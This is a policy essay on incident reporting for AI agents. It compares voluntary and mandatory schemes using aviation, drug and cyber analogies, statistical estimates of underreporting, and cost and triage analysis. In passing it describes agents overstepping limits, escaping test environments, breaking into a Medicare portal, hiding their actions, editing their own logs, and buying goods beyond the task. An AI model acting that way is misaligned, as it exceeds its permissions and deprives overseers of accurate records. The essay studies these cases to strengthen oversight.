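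Most bird-strike reporting is voluntary, although since 2012 air traffic controllers have had to report the strikes they know about. According to AIN (2015), Dolbeer concluded that a general legal duty was unnecessary because the database already received enough reports to track national trends. This is a good reason not to assume that complete reporting depends on a mandate. But the voluntary bird-strike scheme is a poor guide to what voluntary AI reporting would achieve, because a strike at a busy airport has independent witnesses. When an agent oversteps its limits in a developer's test environment, the only evidence may be in the developer's own logs, and the only people who could report it may work for the developer.

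Drug reactions are much easier to overlook, and a doctor who suspects a drug still has to know how to report it. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that found a strong link between underreporting and what health professionals know and think about reporting. A known side effect is usually the drug's fault rather than the doctor's, so fear of blame probably explains only part of the unreported 94%.

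The bird-strike data also offer a way to check whether reporting is becoming more complete. Between 2000 and 2024, reported strikes at the larger airports rose from 12.7 to 41.3 per 100,000 take-offs and landings, but damaging strikes rose only from 1.40 to 1.46. Meanwhile, the average weight of the birds in the reports fell from 0.76 kg to 0.27 kg. The most likely explanation is that people had started reporting small birds as well as large ones. An AI regulator could similarly track a type of incident that is hard to hide, such as an agent taking another company's service offline. If total reports tripled while reports of that type stayed level, better reporting would be a more likely cause than worse behaviour.

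### What stops an AI developer from reporting

Some obstacles to reporting arise before anyone decides whether to report. An agent can take thousands of actions in one run, and a developer that keeps only the final output can't reconstruct them. If a thousand agents share credentials, the logs may show that one of them opened a forbidden file, but not which one or why. A victim has even more trouble working out what happened, as Hugging Face did in July. Without good logs and some way to attribute an agent's actions, a developer can honestly report no incidents even if some occurred.

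Staff then need to know which events to pass on. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found no information about any. The companies may have had internal procedures they didn't publish. OpenAI told the institute that it had protocols for AI safety incidents, with thresholds for escalating a problem and staff on call. But a plan for containing an incident may not specify when staff should inform someone outside the company.

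When a company does recognise a reportable incident, it has several reasons to keep quiet:

- A plaintiff or prosecutor could use the report as evidence of what the company knew and when.
- Customers may compare a developer that has reported three incidents with a rival that has reported none, and choose the rival.
- A full account of how an agent got out may describe an unreleased model, a training method or a security hole that is still open.

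A mandate helps with the second of these more than with the others. Under a voluntary system, the first company to report stands out. If every developer must report, and customers believe they all do, a short list of incidents looks much more normal.

The third obstacle partly depends on who receives the information. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that governments, other developers and independent experts should all see information about risks, incidents and safeguards, but that only governments should see the details of how a developer builds its models. They acknowledge that the two kinds of information overlap. For example, an account of why a safeguard failed may also reveal how the model works.

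### Larger fines and safe harbours

Whether a fine or a safe harbour changes a company's decision depends heavily on how likely the company is to get caught. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer expects to lose $5 million in lawsuits and sales if it reports an incident. If it doesn't report, there is a 30% chance that the incident becomes public anyway, in which case the developer loses the same $5 million and pays a $1 million fine, the maximum for a violation of California's SB 53. Silence costs it 0.3 × $6 million = $1.8 million on average, so a company that thought only about money would keep quiet.

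The fine would have to exceed about $11.7 million to make reporting the cheaper choice. A safe harbour that halved the cost of reporting, to $2.5 million, would not be enough by itself, and neither would raising the chance of discovery to 50%. With both changes, silence would cost $3 million, so the company would do better to report.

Real companies have motives besides avoiding the fine, and being caught can hurt them far more than the fine does, as it did when Cruise lost its California licence. The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is also far larger than California's, at 3% of worldwide turnover. But if the duty to report begins only when a company becomes aware of an incident, a large fine gives it a reason to reduce its legal risk by monitoring less. A law that punishes failure to report therefore needs a separate duty to look for incidents and keep the logs.

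Critics object that safe harbours shield negligence. A developer could ignore three alarms, let its agents break into a hospital's network, file a prompt report and avoid the consequences. This is a serious objection to a broad safe harbour, since the law would protect the conduct that liability is supposed to deter.

Lawmakers could answer much of this objection by limiting the protection. They could bar a regulator from using the report as evidence but let it prove the same facts from other records. They could also deny protection for recklessness and for late or misleading reports, and leave victims' claims for compensation untouched. But each limit weakens the incentive to report, because the incidents a company most wants to hide are often the ones in which it behaved badly.

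The strongest case is for a compromise that gives generous protection to reports of near misses and little to reports of actual harm. Near misses are valuable warnings, and because they injure no one, protecting these reports doesn't deprive a victim of a claim. NASA's reporting system for pilots makes roughly the same distinction by excluding accidents from immunity. No one knows how much a safe harbour would increase reporting by AI developers. GovAI recommends trials, which seems sensible because the benefits are plausible but the remedy has no track record in this industry.

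Kolt and colleagues suggest a different incentive, reciprocity, under which only developers that share safety information would receive what the others share. This would cost little and avoid the problem of negligence, but it would withhold warnings from the developers that share least, which may need them most. A company might also think it can already get the information elsewhere. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, although the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they use the agreement.

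### Employees, victims and evaluators

People outside the reporting chain can make incident reporting more complete by sending their own reports and by making it riskier for a company to hide an incident.

Employees often know the most about unreported incidents. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees in certain safety roles for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53. That would cover an engineer who knew the company had hidden a reportable incident. It would less clearly cover one who thought an alert had received too little attention, because a neglected alert rarely looks like a catastrophe at the time. Whistleblower protection also can't help with incidents the company's monitoring missed.

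Victims can notice incidents that an organization's staff miss. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers found some that staff reports had missed. However, many victims never report. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions* describes a review of 21 studies in which patients did not know that reporting systems existed or were confused about how to use them. Victims of AI incidents may also not know that an AI was involved. A public reporting form is worth having, but it is unlikely to reveal much about AI agents that file plausible paperwork.

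Evaluators, such as government testing institutes, have the opposite strengths. They know they are dealing with an AI, they can keep complete records, and publishing a finding does not damage their reputation. But they see only the models and situations they test. A law could require them to report their findings to the same register the developer uses. If an evaluator reports an incident and the developer doesn't, the regulator learns about both the incident and the developer's reporting.

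### What public databases miss

Several organisations already collect reports of AI incidents without legal powers. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database. Wei and Heim say that all three take submissions from the public, filter them and publish the results. The OECD runs a monitor that searches the web for news reports of AI incidents.

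Kolt and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database contained more than 2,000 reports by April 2024, though the number of incidents may be smaller because several news reports can describe one event. The database covered only tangible harms from AI systems already in use and didn't track near misses. Wei and Heim note that most of its leading contributors come from civil society, not from the companies that hold the logs.

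These databases therefore probably contain many reports of chatbots that embarrassed a well-known company and very few of agents that tried to leave a test environment, so the missing cases are not a random sample.

Searching the logs finds other cases, such as the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, which OpenAI discovered only when it went back through old runs. Such a search proves that cases were missing, but readers can't estimate the total unless the developer also publishes how many runs it searched and what share of known incidents the search finds.

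### Estimating the total from overlap

The overlap between two incomplete lists can sometimes show how much both are missing. Ecologists count fish this way. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch more. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

Suppose a regulator receives reports of 20 incidents, outsiders such as journalists and victims find 30, and six incidents are on both lists. The regulator had heard about six of the outsiders' 30, or 20%. If that share holds for all incidents, its 20 reports are 20% of the total:

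20 × 30 / 6 = 100

The two lists contain 44 different incidents between them, so the estimate implies that another 56 are on neither. The small overlap makes the estimate rough. Four matches would have given a total of 150, and nine would have given 67.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other. For AI this will often be false. Suppose there were really 200 incidents, of which 50 affected outsiders and 150 stayed inside the developers' own systems. Outsiders found 30 of the 50 and none of the 150, while developers reported 10 from each group. The expected overlap is 50 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 6, so the lists look the same as before and the formula still gives 100. The true total is twice that, so reporting completeness is 10% instead of the estimated 20%.

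Calculating separately for each kind of incident only partly solves this. For incidents that affected outsiders, 10 × 30 / 6 gives the correct answer of 50. For incidents inside the developers' systems, the outsiders' list is empty, so this method can't estimate the total. These incidents would give the earliest warning of a gradual loss of control.

What appears on one list can also affect what appears on the other. If a company files a report because a journalist has called, the overlap grows and the estimated total is too low. If journalists ignore incidents that the regulator has already published, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. With two matches instead of six, the estimate would be 300. Poor matching also makes the estimate too high, because two vague descriptions of one incident count as two incidents.

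A random audit avoids most of these problems. An inspector could choose agent runs at random from a developer's complete records, look for control incidents in them, and check how many the developer had reported. Random selection makes the inspector's list of incidents independent of the developer's. The hospital inspectors came close to this by looking for harm themselves instead of waiting for complaints. An audit would need a very large sample if incidents are rare, and it would fail if the agents had altered the logs.

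### What an empty register shows

Suppose the regulator receives no reports in a year. If incidents happen independently of one another, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of receiving none is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of reports. λ equals the number of incidents in a typical year multiplied by reporting completeness.

With ten incidents a year and 6% completeness, λ is 0.6, and the chance of an empty register is 55%. With 90% completeness, λ is 9 and the chance is about 0.01%. The last column of the table gives the highest average number of incidents a year that would still leave the register empty at least one year in 20.

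| Reporting completeness | Chance of no reports if incidents average 10 a year | Chance of no reports if they average 1 a year | Highest average still compatible with an empty year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 55% | 94% | 50 |
| 20% | 14% | 82% | 15 |
| 50% | 0.7% | 61% | 6 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 41% | 3.3 |

Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that the world is dangerous, with an average of ten incidents a year, or safe, with an average of one. If 90% of incidents are reported, a year without reports practically rules out the dangerous world. If only 6% are reported, a year without reports has a probability of 0.55 in the dangerous world and 0.94 in the safe one, so the probability that the world is dangerous falls only from 50% to 37%. The lack of reports is evidence of safety in both cases, but in the second it is far too weak to justify relaxing any precautions.

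The regulator usually won't know how complete its register is. Suppose it thinks that completeness is equally likely to be 6% or 90%, regardless of whether the world is dangerous. After an empty year, the probability of the dangerous world falls from 50% to 29%, while the probability that the register is only 6% complete rises from 50% to 79%, so the empty register is stronger evidence that reporting has failed than that AI is safe.

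Silence can be worthless as evidence even when completeness is sometimes high. If dangerous systems are good at hiding what they do, completeness might be 6% in the dangerous world and 60% in the safe one. If the dangerous world averages ten incidents a year and the safe world averages one, the regulator should expect 0.6 reports a year in either, so a year with no reports is equally likely in both. If the dangerous systems hid even better, silence would be slight evidence of danger.

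AI incidents may also be less independent than the Poisson calculation assumes. One flawed model can cause all ten of a year's incidents, and the developer's monitoring may either catch all ten or miss them all. If the chance that it detects that kind of failure is 90%, the chance of an empty register is 10%, about 800 times the figure in the table.

The reporting threshold matters as much as honesty. If California's first annual report records no critical safety incidents, readers will learn almost nothing from that about how often agents escaped their limits in 2026, because even the Hugging Face breach fell below the law's threshold.

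A regulator could make silence more informative by requiring each developer to periodically sign a statement that it had looked for incidents and found none, describing what it monitored and how many runs it checked. This requirement would go further than the monthly statement that NHTSA dropped in 2025.

A regulator could also measure completeness with planted incidents. With the agreement of a few senior managers, it could have a harmless scripted agent break its limits in 20 different ways and count how many were reported. If 15 were, completeness for that kind of incident would be about 75%, with a plausible range from 51% to 91%. The regulator would learn little about failures that nobody had thought to script.

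## What does mandatory reporting cost, and who bears the cost?

Random audits, planted incidents and fuller logs would make a register of AI incidents more complete, but they cost money. Filing reports is a small part of the cost of a reporting duty. For a similar duty in cybersecurity, the US government expects filing to make up about 5% of industry's costs and learning the rules about 73%. For developers of AI agents, monitoring would probably cost more than either.

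| Cost | Who bears it | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring systems and keeping logs | Developers and the firms that use their systems | More runs, longer storage periods |
| Deciding whether an event qualifies | The reporting company | Vague definitions |
| Filing the report and later updates | The reporting company | Long forms, several recipients |
| Legal review | The reporting company | Fear that the report will end up in court |
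| Receiving and analysing reports | Taxpayers | The need for scarce experts |
| Exposure of sensitive details | The company, and anyone with the same security flaw | More technical detail in a central database |
| Attention spent on trivial reports | The regulator, and whoever a missed warning would have protected | Wide definitions |

Only the work that the law adds counts as a cost of the law, because a careful developer would monitor its agents and keep logs even if it never had to report anything. The last two costs in the table are real but don't appear in anyone's budget.

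### The estimate for cyber incidents

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require organisations in 16 sectors, such as energy, finance and health care, to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The duty is not yet in force. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still going on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

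CISA estimated that its proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), would cost $2.6 billion from 2023 to 2033, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion. It expected the rule to cover 316,244 organisations, which would file 210,525 reports between 2026 and 2033. The cost estimate may change with the final rule.

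| Industry's costs to 2033 | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations outside the rule finding out that it doesn't apply to them | 432 | 30% |
| Covered organisations learning the rule | 502 | 35% |
| Covered organisations reviewing it each year | 122 | 8% |
| Preserving data after an incident | 306 | 21% |
| Filing reports | 79 | 5% |
| Help-desk calls and enforcement | 4 | Under 1% |

About 12.9 million organisations would each spend around a quarter of an hour working out that they are exempt (first row), and this would cost more than five times as much in total as filing all the reports. Stating more clearly who is covered could therefore save more money than shortening the form.

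CISA assumed that a first report takes three hours of staff time at $86.29 an hour, or about $259, and that an update with substantial new facts takes 7.5 hours, or about $647. It expected about half of the organisations that report an incident to file an update, so updates would cost more in total ($41 million) than first reports of incidents ($33 million). An organisation that files a report must also preserve the relevant data for two years, at about $1,000 a year for storage.

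The government would spend far more on each report than the company that files it. CISA expected to need $115.9 million a year, or about $4,400 per report over the eight years of reporting, while filing a report would cost about $375 on average. CISA would have to pay for much of its staff and technology however many organisations the rule covered, so a smaller scheme would probably cost the government more per report.

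These figures are forecasts, and the number of reports is especially uncertain. CISA assumed that 5% of covered organisations would report an incident each year, and used 2% and 10% as alternatives. The total number of reports could then range from 83,760 to 463,850. Under an existing Pentagon reporting requirement, the rate was only 0.725%.

### What the estimate leaves out for AI

The largest item in CISA's estimate for CIRCIA is the cost of learning the rules. That cost would almost disappear under a law like California's SB 53, which covers a handful of developers. The EU's duty for high-risk systems will be more like CIRCIA, because many firms that sell hiring software or exam-marking tools will have to find out whether the law covers them before they have anything to report.

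CISA's three-hour estimate covers gathering the facts and filling in the form, but not, say, a week of argument between engineers and lawyers about whether an agent's action was "significant". Even if an AI report cost 100 times as much as a first cyber report, or about $26,000, a developer that filed 50 a year would spend $1.3 million. That is about 0.26% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which SB 53 treats a developer as large. Filing costs are therefore a weak objection to a duty that covers only the largest AI companies.

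Monitoring is a more serious expense, and CISA's estimate leaves out the cost of detecting incidents. OpenAI had to search billions of past runs to find the Medicare break-in. A duty to look for incidents could cost a developer much more than a duty to report the ones it notices. The law adds only the cost of monitoring that the developer wouldn't have done anyway, and outsiders can't easily tell how much that is.

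The government's share of the cost may not shrink in proportion to the number of reports either. An AI authority that receives 200 reports a year needs far fewer staff than CISA does, but they must be able to read an agent's logs and understand why it acted as it did. AI companies want to hire the same people.

### One event, sixteen notices

AI reporting rules add to state data breach laws and to federal requirements to report cyber incidents, of which CISA counted more than three dozen.

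Suppose an American AI developer is listed on the stock exchange, works for the Pentagon and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. During a test, one of its agents breaks out and copies Pentagon project files and the personal data of customers in 12 states to an outside server. Nobody is hurt. If CIRCIA were in force as proposed, the company would probably owe:

- CISA a report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that the incident had occurred
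- the Pentagon a report within 72 hours, under the contracting rules described in Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*
- investors a public filing within four business days of judging the incident material
- the EU's AI Office a report within five days of learning that its model was involved
- customers notice under 12 different state laws

That makes 16 notices, not counting updates. The deadlines also start at different moments, so the company must track when it suspected a breach, when it judged it to be material and when it knew its own model was responsible. California's SB 53 probably wouldn't require another notice, because nobody was hurt.

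The 16 notices only partly overlap. The Pentagon needs to know which files the agent took, while investors need to know what the breach will cost. Only the report to the AI Office is specifically about AI, so it is the most likely to explain why the agent broke out. If lawmakers merged all these duties into a standard cyber report, the company would save time, but the government might lose the information most relevant to loss of control.

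CIRCIA offers a partial remedy by exempting an organisation from reporting to CISA if another federal agency already requires a report with substantially similar information on a similar timetable and has agreed to share it. But Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) point out in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that the proposed rule didn't identify any existing duty that would qualify. They report that companies from several sectors pressed CISA on this at public meetings in June 2026, and that CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but didn't commit to relaxing the conditions. By late September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing duties, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

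Opponents of state-by-state AI rules have a similar complaint, because California, New York and Illinois each have their own. A large developer can send the same facts to three states cheaply. Having lawyers classify each event under three definitions is more expensive, and the cost grows with every state that writes its own definition. A common form would make filing easier, but reducing the legal work requires common definitions. A single federal duty would solve both problems, but if Congress overrode the state laws before creating one, it would remove binding duties and leave only voluntary guidance.

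### Europe's plan for a single reporting point

The European Commission has proposed a single online portal for incident reports, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The proposal is part of a wider Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI package that the EU adopted in July 2026. Taylor Wessing's *The digital omnibus and incident reporting* sums up the principle as "report once, share many" and lists six sets of rules that the portal would serve, including those on privacy, cybersecurity and the financial sector.

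The portal would save less work than that slogan implies. Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, the reporting triggers, required contents and deadlines would stay the same, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. A company would send its report to one address but still have to work out what each law required.

The proposal also left out AI incidents, as the telecoms company Telefónica notes in *Regulatory Simplification*. If the agent in the example had also copied the data of European customers, the developer could have used the portal for its privacy notice but not for its report to the AI Office. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE argues in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) that the portal should cover the AI Act too.

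Several EU governments reject the portal altogether because they consider it too complex and fear that it would endanger information systems and national security, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. In the first half of 2026, Cyprus, which was chairing the negotiations between governments, proposed that ENISA set up an "information point" on incident reporting instead, and more than a dozen countries supported this. An information point sounds more like a place to find out where to report than a place to submit reports. Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting* raises the concern that one portal could become a single point of failure, and notes that ENISA would apparently keep the sensitive data it received.

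American companies have raised the same concern about CIRCIA. Participants in the June meetings warned that CISA would collect details of their systems, defences and unfixed weaknesses in one place. Reports on escaped agents would carry the same risk. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping technical details out of the first notice and inspecting them on the developer's premises.

CIRCIA also has stronger legal protections than the AI laws in force. Fein and colleagues list an exemption from freedom-of-information requests, a rule that reporting doesn't waive legal privilege, and a ban on using the contents of a report for regulatory enforcement. These protections address the legal risks of reporting, but they wouldn't help if someone stole the database.

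### How a wider definition can hide useful reports

AI companies' main public objection concerns scope. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts a role for incident reporting but wants precise definitions tied to concrete thresholds or kinds of harm. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argues that a broad duty would produce so many reports that regulators would overlook the important ones. The Forum would generally leave near misses to voluntary sharing.

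To see when this objection is right, suppose that a regulator's analysts can read 4,000 reports a year, and that a report is useful if it reveals a danger someone can act on.

| What developers must report | Reports a year | Useful reports | Extra reports per extra useful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that harm an outsider | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Also agents that breach a limit without harming anyone | 200 | 40 | 6 |
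| Also near misses | 2,000 | 70 | 60 |
| Also every attempt that a control blocks | 50,000 | 90 | 2,400 |

Each broader definition adds milder and more common events, most of which reveal nothing new. From the first row to the last, the number of reports rises 2,500-fold, but the number of useful ones rises only ninefold. Under the broadest definition, the analysts can read only 8% of the reports. If they pick these at random, they will find about seven useful ones, fewer than under the narrowest definition.

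Sorting software would help analysts with large volumes of reports, which CISA believes technology can handle. But even if the software raised the chance that someone reads a useful report from 8% to 40%, the analysts would find 36 useful reports, about half as many as in the third row.

The example supports the Forum's warning about broad definitions but not its position on near misses. The regulator does best in the third row, which includes near misses, because its staff can still read every report. With fewer analysts or more near misses, the second row might be better. NASA's reporting system for pilots is useful despite its few alerts because analysts read every report.

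The Forum's alternative also depends on companies volunteering the right information. Under it, a regulator would probably have learned of OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face breach only if OpenAI had chosen to share them.

Two of the Forum's other concerns are easier to meet. It warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to know the root cause by then. A short first notice with a later update largely solves this, although by CISA's figures the update costs more than the notice. The Forum also fears that companies will share less with one another if taking part in an exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. A law could exempt what a company learns about its competitors' incidents while still requiring it to report its own.

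Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that sweeping disclosure rules can burden developers without producing much useful information. He would focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. The Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, would similarly limit mandatory reporting to deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. It would make reporting of near misses and operational failures voluntary.

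A critic of broad mandates and a supporter of a national database both favour a short list of incidents that must be reported. This would keep costs down but, like SB 53, it would leave out most of the early warnings from 2026. One compromise would add a few near misses that an engineer can identify without a lawyer, and let developers report the rest as annual totals. For example, Bloomberg Government mentions an agent that bought a user eggs when it was only supposed to check prices. A regulator might want to know how often this happens, but it doesn't need a separate report on each case.

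### Small and open-source developers

Fixed costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reporting duty costs any developer at least $200,000 a year for log storage, legal advice and part of an engineer's time. That minimum is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $2 million and 0.001% for one that earns $20 billion. Large developers could therefore support a demanding law partly because it would hurt their smaller competitors more.

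Whether an exemption for small companies would spare them the cost of reporting depends on its details. CIRCIA's proposed rule covers any organisation in the 16 sectors that is too large to count as a small business, along with smaller ones that meet criteria specific to their sector. CRN's *CISA*, a trade-press report on the proposal, gives the agency's count of these smaller organisations as 310,855 of the 316,244 covered. The cost to each would be modest, at about $1,600 to learn the rule and $51 a year after that, but an AI duty that included continuous monitoring would cost far more.

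SB 53 mostly avoids burdening small firms, because anyone who can pay for enough computation to reach its threshold can probably afford to file a report. The EU's duty for high-risk systems is harder on them, because it covers a ten-person company that sells a hiring tool as well as a multinational. Exempting small firms entirely would be risky, since that tool might screen a million applicants. It would make more sense to let them send a one-page notice and have the regulator's staff classify the event. Taxpayers would then pay more of the cost, which seems fair because the public benefits from the warning.

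Once an open-source developer has published a model's weights, other people can run copies on their own computers, and the developer can't see what those copies do. Reporting the incidents it learns about would take the developer fairly little work, but it couldn't monitor every use, and a law requiring it to might persuade some developers not to publish their models at all. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring whoever runs an agent to monitor it, and requiring the original developer only to provide a contact address and pass on the serious incidents it hears about. A regulator would still miss some misuse of open models, because some hobbyists and criminals who run copies will report nothing.

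## What must happen after a report for it to serve as a warning?

Collecting reports is a waste of money unless somebody reads them, notices what they have in common and can act on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington after years of recorded close calls, partly because the agency that held the records had not acted on them. Authorities in California, Brussels and Washington now receive reports about AI, but there is little public evidence yet that they would respond to warnings any better.

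### The close calls near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, American Airlines Flight 5342 collided with the helicopter over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls the collision the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

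The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path down the river that crossed the approach to one of the airport's runways. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, her testimony to Congress, NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) says that a helicopter over the east bank at 200 feet, the route's maximum height, would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal descent path. Farther from the bank, the gap was smaller. The helicopter was above the limit when the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

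The FAA's automatic tracking recorded 15,214 "close-proximity events" between airliners and helicopters at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024 (Michigan Public, 2025). That is about one for every 62 airline take-offs and landings. In 85 of these events, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Pilots reported far fewer close calls. A review of one voluntary programme found 85 pilot reports (by coincidence the same number) from nearly five years, or about 18 a year.

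The total looks more alarming in hindsight than it would have in 2024. Most of the 15,214 encounters were not near collisions, since the tracking counted any in which aircraft came within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. The FAA also had no standard measure of "too close", so nobody could easily tell whether Reagan was worse than other airports.

The airport's own controllers gave a much more specific warning. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in 2013, close to where the 2025 collision happened, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or removing that stretch of Route 4. In later years they again proposed moving it. They also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused, partly because it used that term for traffic on the ground. Anyone could have checked the controllers' main point using the helicopter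 chart and the runway's standard descent angle, without data on close calls.

The FAA could have closed the route at any time. It removed the dangerous stretch from its charts on 14 March 2025, three days after the NTSB urgently recommended closing it whenever the runway was in use.

NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its statement of probable cause with the FAA's decision to put the helicopter route so close to a runway approach. It also faults the FAA for not reviewing its routes and data, not acting on recommendations, and relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid one another. It faults the helicopter crew, the tower team and the Army as well. The board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations.

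### Where the warning stopped

After somebody files a report, other people have to take several more steps before it can prevent an accident. Homendy's testimony describes a failure at each step.

| Step | What went wrong around Reagan |
|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | From 2023, tower supervisors no longer had to log when and why they gave one controller both the helicopter and the airliner traffic |
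| Sort the reports (triage) | FAA software flagged 874 events between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none as a near mid-air collision |
| Investigate | FAA rules required a yearly review of helicopter routes, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed these |
| Compare across organisations | The Army did not take part in the FAA's data-sharing programme, and the airline could not see the FAA's proximity data |
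| Reach a finding | Reviewers mostly asked whether someone had broken a rule, not whether the route was dangerous |
| Tell someone who can act | Controllers told senior managers, who did not move the route |
| Give feedback | Controllers recalled getting no explanation, and helicopter operators often didn't know that they had set off an airliner's collision alarm |

Controllers filed 520 voluntary reports related to the airport between January 2011 and August 2023 and told investigators that they felt comfortable filing them, so a shortage of reports was not the main problem. An NTSB presenter did say that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. The same presenter, quoted in Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, said of the FAA's habit of reviewing events one at a time that "the pattern was missed."

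Reviewing reports one at a time is a serious mistake, because the likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of close call is 1.5 times as likely on a dangerous route as on a safe one, and that a reviewer initially puts the chance of danger at 1%. One report raises that to about 1.5%, so it is reasonable to close the file. Ten independent reports raise it to about 37%, because together they multiply the odds of danger by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A reviewer who considers the ten separately will close every file, and each decision will look reasonable. Ten reports of the same event are not independent, so the other nine add little to the first.

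Feedback also matters because operators can act on it themselves. One helicopter operator changed its procedures as soon as it learned that its aircraft had been setting off airliners' alarms, without waiting for a new regulation or a finding about the route as a whole. But the FAA had no established process for telling the people involved, and the other aircraft in an encounter may be hard to identify if nobody tries until months later.

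Hospitals are the usual example of many reports and little learning. Patient safety researchers Carl Macrae and Kaveh Shojania have criticised them for putting much more effort into collecting reports than into investigating them. For example, a nurse might report that two drugs with nearly identical labels are stored side by side in a cupboard. A manager logs the report, reminds staff to be careful and closes it. The labels stay the same, and a hospital across town has the same two drugs in its cupboard. Doubling the number of reports would give the manager twice as much to read without changing the labels. The nurse never hears what happened and may not report the next problem.

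### Who reads the reports about AI?

In California, reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Its California Cybersecurity Integration Center links to a portal where developers and the public can file them confidentially. According to Counsel Stack, SB 53 requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a model in internal use. This is enough for a first notice, but an official with two such reports probably couldn't tell whether two companies' agents had escaped through the same kind of security flaw.

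Cal OES does not appear to have published the number of reports it has received. The number may be very small, given the law's high threshold.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes triage as one of the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. If officials first sort reports by the damage done, they will put an agent that crashed a customer's website ahead of one that harmlessly reached a forbidden server and then edited its log. The second incident is the better warning of a loss of control. Officials would therefore do better to consider from the start whether the failure was new, whether the agent concealed anything, and whether other developers' systems might have the same weakness, as well as how much harm it did.

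Sorting reports this way takes people who understand AI agents, and the competition for them is visible among the Carnegie report's contributors. One of its writers, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES. Another has gone to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

California may also receive only some of the relevant reports. SB 53 lets a developer comply by following a designated federal rule or guidance document with equivalent or stricter standards, even if that document doesn't require reports to California. This would avoid duplicate paperwork, but unless the federal recipient shared its reports, Cal OES would have fewer cases to compare.

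Cal OES cannot order a developer to stop running a model. In November 2026 a panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state that power. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (CalMatters) reports that the panel also wants developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds that companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models. The recommendations have no force unless the legislature adopts them.

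Under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control to issue an emergency order. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Afterwards, Cal OES would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

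The requirement to investigate and update guidance is a good one, but a shutdown order is the wrong trigger for it. Such orders should be very rare, and most of the useful warnings in 2026 came from incidents that would never have justified one. The state would learn more if the requirement also applied to a selection of ordinary reports.

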